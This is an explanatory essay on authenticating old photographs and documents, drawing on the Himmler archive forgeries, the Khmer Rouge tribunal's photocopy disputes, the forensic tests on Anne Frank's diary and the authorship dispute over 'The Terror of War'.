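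As with Meads's photograph of the Lightning, how useful the record is depends on what the doubter suspects. The 1987 register rules out AI, unless someone has swapped the negative or altered the register. It can't show whether the photographer combined two negatives in his darkroom in 1944, because the record office's paperwork starts 43 years later.

### Why the neighbours matter

If the photographer used roll film, frame 14 is on the same piece of film as frames 13 and 15. A forger who wants to add a picture of soldiers shooting prisoners at the bridge therefore needs a strip of film with believable pictures on either side of the false one, a contact sheet that shows the strip, and a line in the caption book, in the photographer's handwriting, at the right place between existing lines. To keep the total at 412 negatives, the forger must also remove a real one, along with its contact print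 and caption, and the 1991 finding aid may still list the missing negative. AI has made the picture itself easier to produce, but it helps much less with the rest of the job, most of which requires getting into the archive and altering old paper records.

The photographer made the negatives, the contact sheets and the notebook, so they don't count as separate evidence. If he meant to deceive people, he would have made all three consistent. The accession register is stronger evidence because someone else made it at another time and had no interest in frame 14. In 1983 the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper was at first impressed by the bulk of the supposed Hitler diaries, some sixty volumes, but they fitted together because one man, Konrad Kujau, had written them all.

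The evidence that a document's place among other papers provides is also easily lost. *Pressing Evidence* (Elander and Hughes, 2024) describes how papers and photographs lay scattered over the S-21 prison when a Vietnamese army unit reached it in January 1979. The new museum's staff, who had no archival training and were short even of pens and paper, sorted an estimated 700,000 pages by type and then alphabetically, so that people looking for missing relatives could find a name. Probably nobody knew the original order by then, and putting the relatives first was understandable, but anything a paper's original position could have shown about it was lost. The records still overlap in content. The prison photographed its prisoners, opened a file on each adult and kept summaries of the confessions, so a false paper about one prisoner would have to be consistent with several others.

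### Forged papers in real files

In May 2005 the writer Martin Allen published *Himmler's Secret War*, which cited documents indicating that Britain had assassinated the SS chief Heinrich Himmler. Two earlier books by Allen had also contradicted the standard history of the war. *Writer based books on forged national archive files*, in The Irish Times, lists among their claims that the Duke of Windsor leaked secrets to help Hitler. Readers who followed the footnotes to the UK National Archives found the papers in the cited files, but the papers were forgeries that someone had planted there.

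The National Archives' catalogue entry *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* gives the history. An eminent historian of the war wrote to the archive in October 2004 to question some of the documents, but a limited examination by staff reached no firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton of the *Daily Telegraph* raised the matter again, and the newspaper paid a private laboratory to test five papers under the archive's supervision. After all five proved false, the Metropolitan Police and government laboratories took over the investigation, which found 29 forged documents in total. In 2006 the Crown Prosecution Service decided not to prosecute anyone. The Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005) reports that Allen said he had been set up and didn't know who had done it.

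The number of files is less certain than the number of papers. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the forger slipped the 29 papers into 12 files, and The Irish Times also gives 12 files. The catalogue lists 12 files whose papers failed laboratory tests. It also lists two more files, containing six papers that nobody tested but that staff judged to be likely forgeries from their formatting, dating and style. The catalogue doesn't make clear whether the total of 29 includes those six. The dates of the planting are also uncertain. Both newspapers put it in 2000 or later, but the first of the three books came out in 2000, so at least one paper was probably in place by then.

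All the archive's paperwork in this case could have been correct. The files were real government files that had come to the archive in the proper way and were kept in a controlled store. But custody was documented for whole files, and a national archive's catalogue doesn't normally describe every sheet inside them. Reading-room rules against removing papers do little to stop someone from adding one. Request slips would show who had ordered a file, but an innocent researcher who found and cited a planted paper would have left much the same slips as the person who planted it.

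Related records were more useful than the custody paperwork in exposing the forgeries. A real letter from a minister in 1945 tends to leave a carbon copy, an entry in a register or an answer in another department's file. Fenton told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that other allegations resting on the forgeries had no support elsewhere. Comparing the papers with each other also helped. In a *Financial Times* article, excerpted by History News Network as *Martin Allen*, Fenton reported that the forger had typed all 29 on only four typewriters, although they were supposed to come from various branches of the government and armed services. The six untested papers were judged by a form of diplomatics that Mabillon would have recognised. For others, laboratory work on the letterheads, some of which were laser-printed, settled the matter.

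Twenty-nine papers is a tiny number in a collection of this size, so the prior odds that any given sheet is forged remain very low. The odds are much higher for a sensational sheet that no earlier historian noticed and that nothing in any other file supports. The archive tightened its security afterwards and planned cameras for the research areas. In 2007 staff moved the forgeries into a separate series, arranged by the file in which each had turned up. Keeping them was right, because someone following an old footnote in 2026 can still find out what the cited paper was and why it is no longer in its original file.

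John Drewe tampered with archives more deliberately, because he needed them to sell paintings. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, the painter John Myatt produced about 200 pictures in the manner of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists, and Drewe sold them as genuine. A careful buyer would want to know where such a picture had been since the 1950s, so Drewe presented himself as a researcher and benefactor, gave the Tate £20,000 for its archive, and got access to records there and at other London institutions. He put photographs of Myatt's paintings, along with forged papers, among the genuine records of galleries and exhibitions, and altered old catalogues to match, so dealers and auction houses that checked the archives found the paintings there.

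These buyers had done what the textbooks recommend, but they treated the painting and the archive entry as independent evidence when Drewe had arranged for both. They could hardly have spotted the error. The scheme collapsed after his former partner took incriminating papers to the authorities, and in 1999 a court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison. Police recovered fewer than half of the paintings, and the archives may not have found all the insertions.

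Both cases suggest that anyone who relies on a document in an archive should have evidence that someone saw, copied or listed it there before the dispute gave anybody a reason to plant it. A microfilm from the 1970s that shows the sheet in its place would do, as would a citation by an earlier historian.

### When there is no institution

Most old photographs have never been held in an archive. The earliest evidence of who owned them is a relative's memory, and they often change hands next in a house clearance. Collectors and dealers may know who sold them a picture but not who had it earlier, and auction catalogues often deliberately omit the seller's name.

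A family can prepare for a challenge to the pictures by photographing the box before sorting it and by keeping the original order and the envelopes, which may have a processing laboratory's stamp or a postmark. The oldest person who remembers the pictures can write down what they know, then sign and date it. Copies that left the house long ago are especially useful. A print that an aunt took to Canada in 1952 is better evidence of the state of the negative that year than ten prints from the family's shoebox, because nobody who tampered with the shoebox could have reached it. Depositing a list and scans with a local library gives the family a dated record held by an outsider, which can't repair the earlier gap in custody but stops it from growing.

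Giving a private collection to an archive doesn't fill earlier gaps in its custody record. Elander and Hughes mention that in 2012 an anonymous donor gave what appeared to be original S-21 prisoner portraits to the Documentation Center of Cambodia (DC-Cam), a private archive in Phnom Penh. DC-Cam could account for the portraits from then on, but there is no one to question about the previous three decades unless DC-Cam knows who the donor is. The best evidence that the portraits are genuine would be a match with negatives or prisoner files that stayed in the museum at the prison site.

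### Photocopies in the Khmer Rouge trials

DC-Cam was also central to one of the largest courtroom disputes about custody. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, and about a quarter of the population died. In 2011 the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a tribunal set up by Cambodia and the United Nations, began trying three surviving leaders: Nuon Chea, Ieng Sary and Khieu Samphan. Much of the documentary evidence came from DC-Cam, which had started in the 1990s as a field office of a Yale University research programme. It reportedly had more than a million documents and by its own count gave the tribunal over 500,000 pages, all of them copies, according to Elander and Hughes.

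Nuon Chea refused to accept black-and-white copies of party magazines, saying he couldn't judge from them whether the magazines were authentic. His lawyers asked the judges to insist on originals wherever these existed. At hearings in January 2012, the defence teams broadened their challenge. *Case 002 Evidentiary Hearing* (DeFalco, 2012) reports both sides' arguments at length, though DeFalco was DC-Cam's legal adviser and hardly neutral. Khieu Samphan's lawyers argued that the fact that Prime Minister Hun Sen had given some minutes to DC-Cam in 1995 proved little about the minutes themselves. They asked who had found them and whether the document was a copy, or a copy of a copy. In their view, the chain of custody had to include all the earlier holders, not only the current one.

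The defence also argued that DC-Cam wanted convictions. Nuon Chea's lawyers called its director, Youk Chhang, a "partisan researcher", which Chhang dismissed to the Phnom Penh Post as "pitiful". The objection had some merit, because Jenkinson's ideal custodian has no stake in later disputes, and DC-Cam had set out to collect material for a legal reckoning. But a collector's bias mostly affects which papers the archive holds. It can produce a one-sided collection of genuine documents, and Nuon Chea's lawyers accepted on the second day of Chhang's testimony that they were not accusing DC-Cam of forging any.

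The prosecutors replied that nobody could reconstruct the full custody of papers more than thirty years old, and turned to the documents themselves. The issue numbers of the party magazine *Revolutionary Flag* were consistent with its dates, and former employees of the propaganda ministry had described how they produced it. Minutes of one leadership meeting recorded a plan for an airport at Kampong Chhnang, and construction started soon afterwards. Khieu Samphan had himself relied on the disputed minutes to argue that he was not a member of the committee in question. Ieng Sary's lawyers answered that a logo or a name on a page authenticates nothing, which is true of any single feature, since a forger can copy it. The airport plan is harder to dismiss as a forgery if the minutes were written before construction began, but the prosecution had to prove that they were.

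The judges then heard Chhang and his deputy, Vanthan Dara Peou. The ECCC's *Decision on Objections to Documents Proposed to Be Put Before the Chamber* (2012) summarises their evidence, which described a simpler route from donor to reader. When a document arrives, staff ask about its source, copy it, lock the original away, catalogue it and enter it in a public database. They judge its age from its colour and condition, and from its language, because Khmer Rouge documents use a distinctive vocabulary. DC-Cam did no forensic testing. Chhang also said that nobody could have forged more than a million documents.

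On 9 April 2012 the judges rejected all the objections to the provenance of DC-Cam's documents. They had already ruled that originals carry more weight than photocopies, and that the tribunal's rules did not require a witness to authenticate each document, although testimony about custody would help them decide what a document was worth. They now found DC-Cam's methods reliable and saw no reasonable ground to fear tampering, so they gave its documents from the Khmer Rouge period a rebuttable presumption of authenticity. This meant they would treat the documents as authentic unless someone gave a reason not to. The judges added that DC-Cam still had the originals and that the defence could have asked to see any it seriously doubted. Chhang had testified that no party had asked. DC-Cam's *Procedures for Accessing Documents* allow such requests where there is a genuine question about authenticity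 or a need for forensic analysis.

Most of this is persuasive. The defence had objected to documents by the hundred, usually without identifying anything wrong with a particular one, and the judges were right to want more. Chhang's argument from volume is weaker than it looks, though. It answers the theory that someone invented the whole archive, but a forger needs only one telling page, and the 29 forgeries in London sat among millions of genuine papers. DC-Cam's procedures also could not establish much about what happened to a paper between 1979 and the day it arrived.

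The judges also refused a request from Nuon Chea's lawyers for two fields from DC-Cam's database, one giving the source and former owners of each item and the other showing whether DC-Cam had the original or a copy. The judges said that the defence had shown no need for the fields. Yet Chhang had testified, as Elander and Hughes point out, that when the true original was in an archive abroad, DC-Cam catalogued its own main copy as the "original". The judges' statement that DC-Cam kept the originals of all these documents may therefore have been too broad, and the second field was the obvious place to check.

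In December 2012 the ECCC issued a second decision under the same title, addressing the complaint that no one could check several of the copies against their originals. The judges held that this affected how much weight a copy deserved, not whether they could consider it. By then the prosecutors had identified 2,384 documents on their lists as coming from DC-Cam. The tribunal follows the civil-law tradition, in which professional judges admit most documents and assess them at the end, so the ruling would not carry over to every national court.

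The argument continued into the next trial. *Veracity of evidence called into question* (Harfenist, 2015) reports that Nuon Chea's lawyer, Victor Koppe, was still objecting to photocopies, this time of records from a district in Takeo province. Koppe told the judges that if the originals were unavailable, the copies should have "limited value". He was no longer asking the judges to exclude the copies, and they had already moved partway towards his position on the weight of photocopies in 2012.

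## Examining the physical original

A photocopy keeps a document's words but loses nearly everything a laboratory could test. The paper is new, toner has replaced the ink, and the dents from the pen are gone. Lawyers therefore have good reason to ask for originals, as Nuon Chea's lawyers did, and the owner of a disputed photograph has good reason to find out early whether the negative or an early print survives.

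Physical tests mostly check whether an object is as old as people claim, and they are much better at disproving a claimed date than confirming it. A genuine print from 1930 can't contain a chemical that nobody manufactured until 1954. But a chemical sold in 1930 may still have been sold in 1980, so finding it proves little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modern additive turns up in 60 of every 100 later prints passed off as 1930s originals and, through contamination, in one of every 1,000 genuine 1930s prints. If an examiner finds the additive, the likelihood ratio is 0.001/0.6, so the odds that the print is genuine fall by a factor of 600. If the examiner doesn't find it, the ratio is 0.999/0.4, so the odds rise by a factor of only about 2.5. Most dating tests are similar, in that they can give strong evidence against a claimed date but only mild support for it. An honest laboratory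 will therefore usually report that a genuine object's materials are "consistent with" the claimed date, because that is often all the test can show.

### Photographic paper

Optical brighteners are dyes that absorb ultraviolet light and give off blue light, which makes yellowish paper look whiter. Manufacturers began adding them to photographic paper in the early 1950s. An examiner can check for them in a minute, without harming the print, by shining a long-wave ultraviolet lamp on its back and margins in a dark room. Paper with brighteners glows blue-white, while older paper usually looks dull.

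Testing photographic paper for brighteners became well known because of a dispute over prints by Lewis Hine, the American photographer of child labour, who died in 1940. In the 1990s collectors paid high prices for prints they believed Hine had made himself. Many came from Walter Rosenblum, a respected New York photographer who had known Hine. Some buyers wondered why there were so many, and in such good condition. Paul Messier, a photograph conservator, and Walter Rantanen, a specialist in paper fibres, examined some of the prints and found brighteners in a number of them. Nobody made paper with brighteners until about ten years after Hine's death, so he could not have printed or signed those sheets. Rosenblum denied wrongdoing and reached a settlement with a group of dealers.

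The dispute was about the age of the prints, not whether Hine had photographed the workers in them. Their age makes a great difference to their price but much less to their value as evidence of working conditions.

The affair also showed how little anyone knew about dating photographic paper. Messier began buying old packets of it and built a reference collection of several thousand samples, now at Yale University. In 2005 he and three colleagues published a survey of brighteners in dated papers. It supported the early 1950s as the time when brighteners came into use, but many later papers had none. A print that glows therefore probably dates from about 1950 or later, while one that doesn't could be from any decade. Detergent, glue or a modern mount can also transfer brighteners to an old print, so a patchy glow is weaker evidence than an even one.

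Other properties of the paper can help date it. If the sheet has a plastic coating, it is from the 1960s or later. Thickness, gloss, texture and tint together may match the sheet to a particular brand and period, if the reference collection includes that paper.

Many manufacturers also printed a name or design on the back. Collectors have worked out approximate dates for these marks from postmarked postcards. On Kodak's Azo postcard paper, for example, four triangles pointing upwards around the stamp box usually indicate a card from about 1904 to 1918. Such marks typically narrow the date of manufacture to ten or twenty years, and a photographer could have kept the paper for years before using it. Processing laboratories sometimes added date stamps, as on the 2001 print of Prince Andrew with Virginia Giuffre, but these are evidence of when the photograph was printed rather than when the paper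 was made.

### Film edges, ink and typewriters

Film manufacturers expose identifying marks outside the picture area before selling the roll. These may include the brand and the word "safety" or "nitrate", which identifies the type of plastic base. Kodak first sold Tri-X in 35mm rolls in 1954, so a 35mm negative with that name along its edge dates from 1954 or later. Kodak also marked its cine film with small symbols for the year of manufacture, repeating the sequence every twenty years.

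In 1995 the London producer Ray Santilli released footage of a supposed autopsy on an alien in 1947. The edge code on a piece of film he supplied matched 1927, 1947 and 1967, because the symbols repeat in cycles. No independent examiner ever tested a piece that showed the alien, and in 2006 Santilli admitted that the footage was staged, though he called it a reconstruction of a real film. An edge code can identify the exact year of manufacture within a cycle, but an examiner needs other evidence to choose the cycle. The code also doesn't show how long the roll went unused, and it dates only the strip that it is on.

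To identify an ink, a chemist can separate its dyes and compare the pattern with a library of known inks. The US Secret Service keeps one with more than 10,000 samples. If the ink matches one first sold in 1968, the writing must date from 1968 or later. Other tests measure how much solvent is left in ballpoint ink, but most of it evaporates within about two years. These tests might expose a letter dated 1962 that somebody wrote last month, but they couldn't show whether a letter was written in 1962 or 1992.

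Examiners used several of these methods on the Hitler diaries in 1983. West German government laboratories found a whitener from the 1950s in the paper and polyester in the bindings, and determined that the ink had been applied recently. Handwriting experts had already judged the diaries genuine, but some of the supposedly genuine Hitler documents they used for comparison were also the work of the diaries' forger, Konrad Kujau, so the handwriting matched.

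An examiner of a typed document starts with the typeface and letter spacing, which can identify the typewriter's make and the earliest year it was on sale. They don't give a useful latest date, because people use typewriters for decades. Each machine also develops faults, such as a chipped "e" or a "t" that prints too low, which can show that several letters came from the same machine. This kind of comparison tied the 29 forgeries at the UK National Archives to four typewriters. Because faults accumulate, they can also help date a letter. If an office's dated letters survive, an examiner may be able to place an undated one after the "e" chipped in March and before the "t" slipped in October. Comparing faults works less well for the interchangeable type balls that IBM introduced in 1961, since a typist could move one from machine to machine.

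Writing on a pad dents the sheets underneath. To read the dents, an examiner covers the sheet with thin plastic film, charges the film to several thousand volts and spreads toner over it. The toner collects in the dents and can reveal words that are invisible on the page. The dents can show the order in which someone wrote a set of papers, but not the date, and that order can disprove a false account of how the person wrote them. In the Birmingham Six case, such tests helped show that detectives' notes of one interview were not the contemporaneous record the detectives had sworn they were. In 1991, the Court of Appeal in London quashed the six men's convictions for pub bombings.

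### Carbon from nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the radioactive carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's air. The level peaked in about 1963 and has fallen since. Plants take in carbon as they grow, so the fibres in paper reflect the carbon-14 level in the air at that time. So does the gelatin in photographic emulsion, which comes from animals that ate plants. A laboratory burns a sample weighing a few milligrams or less and measures its carbon-14. If the level is clearly higher than would occur naturally, some of the material grew after about 1955.

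Experts had long doubted that a painting in the Peggy Guggenheim Collection in Venice was by Fernand Léger, who died in 1955. In 2014 physicists in Florence tested the canvas and found that its fibres came from plants that had grown in 1959 or later.

Carbon-14 from nuclear weapons tests can date a plant that grew in one season to within a year or two, although most readings fit two dates because the level in the air rose and then fell. Wood pulp gives less precise dates because a tree adds rings over decades and a paper mill mixes them together. The method is almost useless for older paper, because natural variation gives material from the late seventeenth century to the 1940s overlapping dates. It can't distinguish a sheet made in 1844 from one made in 1944. It is also becoming less effective against new forgeries, because burning fossil fuel dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. By about 2021,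 the level in the northern hemisphere had fallen roughly to where it was before the tests, so paper made from newly grown cotton could now pass for paper made before them.

### Anne Frank's diary

Anne Frank wrote her diary between June 1942 and August 1944, mostly while hiding from the Nazis with seven other people in Amsterdam. Three diary books survive, along with loose sheets on which she rewrote her entries, hoping to publish them. Miep Gies, who had helped the group, found the papers after their arrest. Anne died in Bergen-Belsen in 1945, and her father, Otto, published an edited version of the diary in Dutch in 1947.

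The first claims that Anne Frank's diary was a forgery appeared in obscure Swedish and Norwegian periodicals in 1957 and 1958, according to the Anne Frank House's *Otto Frank and the attacks on the authenticity of the diary*. They named the American novelist Meyer Levin as the real author. Full Fact's *Diary of Anne Frank not written by American novelist after WW2* (2024) explains that Levin had sued Anne's father, Otto Frank, over a stage version and won $50,000, which deniers present as payment for writing the diary. But Levin first read the book in 1950, in French, three years after it was published in Dutch. Other deniers claimed that Otto had written it, or that no girl of Anne's age could have.

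Otto Frank fought these claims in court. In 1960 handwriting experts in Hamburg reported that all the writing was Anne's, including the corrections. A German teacher who had called the diary a forgery then withdrew the claim, and Otto Frank accepted a settlement. He later regretted settling because others treated it as insufficient proof. In 1976 and 1978 Ernst Römer and Edgar Geiss handed out leaflets in Hamburg calling the diary a swindle. Both were convicted and appealed, and the appeal court ordered new tests.

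In April 1980, experts sampled the paper and ink of Anne Frank's diary in a town hall in Birsfelden, Switzerland. Heimsath (2013), in *Trotz allem glaube ich an das Gute im Menschen*, a study of the diary's reception in West Germany, describes the four-page report by Werner, an expert from the federal police (BKA). Werner found no optical brighteners in any of the paper, and the binding thread did not fluoresce. The ink was a type in common use before 1950, though its exact age could not be determined. All of this fitted the 1940s. But Werner also reported that the loose sheets had corrections in black, green and blue ballpoint, which he said had been on the market only since 1951. He didn't say where the corrections were or how many there were.

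*Der Spiegel*, a respected news magazine, reported this in October 1980 and combined it with the 1960 handwriting report. If one person had written everything, including the corrections, and some corrections were in ballpoint, then that person must have written the whole diary after the war. This argument holds only if the handwriting experts and Werner were describing the same marks, which the magazine had not checked. Staff at the Anne Frank Foundation did not help the diary's case when they told Dutch newspapers that the corrections were small post-war clarifications made at Otto Frank's request. He had died in August and could not be asked.

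The date of the first edition should have raised doubts about this argument, because the book had been in Dutch shops since 1947 and so could not have been composed in 1951. A sceptic would have to argue instead that someone produced the manuscript later to match the book, and only an examination of the manuscript could test that claim.

Otto Frank had left the papers to the Dutch state, and the national institute for war documentation asked the state forensic laboratory to examine them. The laboratory's report, by H. J. J. Hardy, is more than 250 pages long. According to the Anne Frank House's *The authenticity of the diary of Anne Frank*, the laboratory found that Anne wrote mostly in grey-blue fountain-pen ink, with some red ink, coloured pencil and black pencil.

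The laboratory used infrared light to analyse the glue and fibres in the bindings, because different substances absorb different wavelengths. Full Fact reports that both were of types commonly used when Anne was writing, and that the glue was not the type that became common after 1950. It also reports that X-ray fluorescence, which identifies the chemical elements in a material, dated the paper to between 1939 and 1942. Dating paper that precisely would require good dated samples for comparison, since the elements alone don't indicate a year. Heimsath quotes Hardy's more cautious conclusion that none of the tests gave any indication that the diaries, the loose sheets or the ink were later than their supposed dates.

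The handwriting comparison did more to identify the author. Hardy compared the diary with letters and cards Anne had written and with her entries in a friend's poetry album. Because the diary covers two years of adolescence, and deniers had objected that the writing looked too grown-up, Hardy also studied how children's handwriting develops. The laboratory examined samples from Anne's classmates too, which can help distinguish habits taught at school from a pupil's own.

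Römer and Geiss's side then challenged the comparison material, claiming that the German military censor's stamps on some of the postcards had not been used in the Netherlands. The Hitler diaries show why comparison material is worth checking. The court asked Artur Vogt, a specialist in censored wartime mail, who confirmed that the stamps were genuine. Hardy concluded, with a probability bordering on certainty, that Anne had written the papers.

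The ballpoint ink that is the deniers' best evidence of forgery appears among the papers but not in the diary's text. Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Anne Frank's Diary*, which draws on the Dutch institute's critical edition, locates it on two loose scraps in someone else's handwriting and in some page numbers added later. It suggests that Otto Frank probably put the scraps there. The Anne Frank House attributes them instead to a handwriting expert who examined the diary in 1959. The latter is more likely, because in 1987 a Hamburg man named Ockelmann identified the writing as his mother's, and she had worked on that examination.

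When Werner later gave evidence to the Hamburg court, he could remember only one ballpoint correction, a word in green. He had looked at the originals again in the Netherlands and had not found it. The judges never established whether the correction existed, and thought it unimportant because so many people had handled the papers. In 1990 they found that the diary was not a forgery and convicted both men of defamation.

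By then the ballpoint story was ten years old. The BKA did not state until July 2006 that its 1980 report could not be used to cast doubt on the diary. The Anne Frank House (2023) reported that in February 2023 someone projected a slogan calling Anne the "inventor of the ballpoint pen" onto the building where she had hidden. A year later, Full Fact checked a Facebook post claiming that the BKA had found "significant" portions in ballpoint and no match to Anne's handwriting. But the court had asked Werner only about paper and writing materials. The 1980 report would have been much harder to misuse if it had included a photograph and page number for each ballpoint mark.

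Physical examination also helped with a gap in custody. In 1998 Cor Suyk, a former employee of the Anne Frank House, produced five unknown sheets and said that Otto Frank had given them to him for safekeeping. Otto Frank was dead, so the custody record depended largely on Suyk's word. Anne Frank House's *The diary of Anne Frank* reports that the forensic laboratory compared the sheets with the other loose pages and again concluded, with its highest degree of certainty, that the same person had written them. The laboratory could do this because it had hundreds of undisputed pages for comparison, which few families have for a grandparent's letter.

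### The negative of "The Terror of War"

On 8 June 1972 a South Vietnamese aircraft mistakenly dropped napalm on civilians and soldiers near the village of Trang Bang. A photographer took a picture of nine-year-old Kim Phuc running down the road, naked and badly burned. A few days later, Richard Nixon wondered on a White House tape whether the picture was "fixed". Nobody in the current dispute over who took the picture thinks it was. The negative survives, and other photographers and two television crews recorded the same children on the same road.

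The Associated Press (AP) credited the 1972 photograph "The Terror of War" to Nick Ut, a 21-year-old on its Saigon staff, who won a Pulitzer Prize for it. In January 2025 the documentary *The Stringer* claimed that the photographer was Nguyen Thanh Nghe, a freelance who says he sold the picture to AP for $20. Its main source is Carl Robinson, then a photo editor in the Saigon office, who says that his boss, Horst Faas, who died in 2012, told him to change the name to Ut's. In May, AP (2025) published a long report on its investigation, which took almost a year and included an examination of the negative.

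A film camera has a metal frame, the film gate, that limits which part of the film the light reaches. The gate's corners and any nicks or dirt show up around the edge of each negative. Some photographers in Vietnam filed notches into the gate to mark their pictures. Prints usually leave out the edge, so this comparison requires a negative. AP found 84 negatives from Trang Bang in its archive and used their edges to sort them into four groups, one for each camera. It also rescanned about 1,000 other negatives from the war, individually and by hand, and found no match for the famous Trang Bang negative.

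Ut had said for decades that he took the picture with a Leica M2. AP borrowed the camera, which he had lent to a museum in 2008, and shot three rolls through it on Tri-X, the film used for the picture. The edges of the frames didn't match those of the original negative. This was weak evidence on its own, because nobody knew whether the camera had been repaired or damaged since 1972. Ut suggested it was a different camera of the same model, and said several of his cameras had been stolen during the war. AP then shot dozens of rolls with more than a dozen cameras, including other Leicas, Nikons and Pentaxes. It found that frame edges varied a good deal between Leica models, and that those from some Nikons resembled those from some Pentaxes.

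In March 2025 the investigators tried measuring the picture. A 35mm frame is nominally 36 by 24 millimetres, but camera brands differ by fractions of a millimetre, and Leica frames are generally a little wider than those from a Nikon or a Pentax. The famous frame was narrower than one that AP believed came from a Leica. AP concluded that the camera was probably not a Leica and was likely a Pentax.

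These differences are very small, and film shrinks as it ages, which could distort measurements of a fifty-year-old negative. Comparing proportions, as AP did, or comparing the negative with others from the same period should reduce the effect of shrinkage. AP also warned that its work was less precise than a formal forensic analysis. The evidence against a Leica is stronger than the evidence for a Pentax, because a narrower frame also fits some Nikons, which Ut carried.

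If the camera was a Pentax, this favours Nghe, who says he used one. Ut had always listed his cameras as two Leicas and two Nikons. But when AP asked, he said he had also used Pentaxes, including one that had belonged to his brother, an AP photographer who died in the war. His brother's widow confirmed giving it to him, and AP found other wartime negatives by Ut that appeared to have been taken with a Pentax. Ut said Faas had told him the picture came from a Leica. A Pentax frame is still more probable if Nghe took the picture, but nobody can say by how much without knowing which cameras Ut carried that day.

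More of the film might have settled who took the photograph. AP has only the famous frame and the one next to it, because its darkroom normally cut out a chosen picture with its neighbour and either returned the rest to the photographer or threw it away. An earlier frame on the roll could have shown where the photographer had been standing, or matched a scene that Ut is known to have covered. Thousands of AP's other Vietnam negatives were thrown away after the war.

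The other main evidence against Ut is television footage. Shortly after the picture was taken, a camera crew from the British broadcaster ITN filmed a blurred figure some way back along the road, and AP thinks it looks like Ut. INDEX, a research group in Paris that worked for the film-makers, put the figure about 60 metres from the ITN camera. The film-makers argued that Ut couldn't have taken the photograph, got that far away and then walked calmly back.

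AP built its own 3D model of the road, using photographs and NBC footage that the film had not used. The model could not produce a precise distance because the road had few objects of known size, nobody knew the zoom setting on the ITN camera, and the famous picture could have come from either a 35mm or a 50mm lens. AP estimated 28.8 to 48 metres from the ITN camera to the figure. It added 4 to 8 metres because the photographer stood further up the road than the ITN crew, for a total of 32.8 to 56 metres, with an error of about 20 per cent either way. AP thought Ut would have had at least nine to 13 seconds to cover that distance.

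With the error included, the distance could be anything from 26 to 67 metres. Covering 26 metres in 13 seconds is a gentle jog, but covering 67 metres in nine seconds would be a hard sprint even for someone not carrying several cameras. The model therefore can't exclude Ut. It does show that INDEX's single estimate of 60 metres was falsely precise, although that distance is within AP's range. Ut told AP that he might have been the figure. He said he had run ahead of the children to photograph them with a long lens, and turned back when they stopped.

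The additional pictures were at least as useful as the model. One by David Burnett, another photographer on the road, shows Ut ahead of him at the barbed wire, facing the children as they run from the village. Ut could have reached the right spot from there. The NBC footage shows a military photographer, Huynh Cong Phuc, raising his camera close to where the famous picture was taken. This undermines the film's claim that only Nghe was in position.

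World Press Photo (2025), the Dutch foundation that had named the picture its photo of the year, examined much of the same evidence and reached a different decision. Its investigators thought it "highly unlikely" that Ut was the photographer and considered Nghe and Phuc the most plausible candidates. Because Ut looks so composed in the footage, they thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that he had returned along the road, whether the distance was 30 metres or 60. The foundation suspended Ut's credit without giving it to anyone else, while AP kept his name on the picture. The foundation stressed that the photograph's authenticity was not in question.

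AP and World Press Photo applied different standards. AP removes a challenged credit only if there is definitive evidence that the credited person didn't take the picture, while World Press Photo asked whether it could still vouch for Ut as the photographer. A 30 per cent chance that Ut took it, for example, would be enough for AP to keep the credit but far too low for World Press Photo to vouch for him.

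AP and World Press Photo also gave different weight to witnesses. Of the people AP heard from who had been on the road, only Nghe questioned Ut's authorship. Burnett remembers Ut coming out of the darkroom with a wet print. Robinson had himself named Ut as the photographer in letters. World Press Photo relied mainly on the visual evidence because memories become unreliable over time. That is sensible for details such as who stood where, but Burnett's memory of the darkroom is harder to dismiss because he had described it in print years before the dispute. AP was investigating its own former staff and its most famous picture, but it still published the finding about the Pentax, which damaged the account it had given for fifty years.

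### Old materials and new pictures

Most of these tests date materials, and a forger can buy old materials. Old books often have blank pages at the back, which a forger can use for a document. People also sell unused photographic paper from the 1940s online, in the same market where Messier bought his reference samples. This paper is harder to use because it slowly fogs and loses sensitivity, but some packets still give an acceptable print, particularly with chemicals that reduce the fog.

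A forger can also put a new picture on old stock. They can print an AI-generated image as a negative on clear plastic, lay it on the old paper, expose the paper to light and develop it in a tray. The result is a real silver print without brighteners, and it may have a correct maker's mark on the back. To make a fake negative, the forger can photograph a good screen with an old camera. Expired film from the 1970s would have the right edge codes. A microscope may reveal printer dots or screen pixels if the forger was careless. Otherwise the examiner has to look for errors in the picture itself or for evidence outside it.

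Forging a photograph on period materials takes more skill and money than posting a digital file, and a forger who wants a whole roll must invent believable neighbouring frames. But because forgers can obtain old materials, passing a test of the materials is weaker evidence that a photograph is genuine. If a print first surfaces in 2026 on paper from 1944, the paper rules out a forger who used modern materials but not one who bought old paper. The same paper is much stronger evidence when an archive can show that it has held the print since 1987.

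Some tests also damage the object. An ultraviolet lamp is harmless, but ink analysis may require removing tiny plugs from the pen strokes, and radiocarbon dating destroys its sample. It therefore makes sense to start with the harmless tests and stop if one of them excludes the claimed date. An owner may also have good reasons to refuse a particular test. In 1979 the Holocaust denier David Irving pressed Otto Frank to let a firm of Irving's choosing examine Anne Frank's diary, and suggested that a refusal would mean Frank had something to hide. Frank had already agreed to tests by the Hamburg court's expert, on condition that the sampling took place in his presence.

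The other limit is scale. A laboratory that tested one object every working day would need about 4,000 years to test a million. An archive could test a random sample instead. If 300 items all passed a perfect test, the archive could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the collection was forged. But a collection of a million could then still include up to 10,000 forgeries, and a sample of this size would almost certainly miss 29 planted sheets. In practice, laboratories examine the few objects that somebody already doubts and will pay to have tested, as the *Daily Telegraph* did with five of the Himmler papers.

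## Testing an image when only a copy survives

Examiners cannot run most laboratory tests on a scan or a photocopy. A scan also omits the back of the print unless somebody scanned that too, and a scan of a negative cropped to the picture area omits the edge codes and the outline of the film gate. Grain, blur, tone and geometry may survive.

Grain is usually the first evidence lost in copying. A 35mm frame scanned at 4,000 dots per inch becomes a file about 5,700 pixels wide, which is enough to show clumps of grain. If someone then shrinks the file to 1,000 pixels wide and saves it as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to save space, little of the grain remains. Copying also often raises contrast, which distorts the tones. Geometry lasts best, since a post and its shadow stay in the same relation to each other even in a poor copy.

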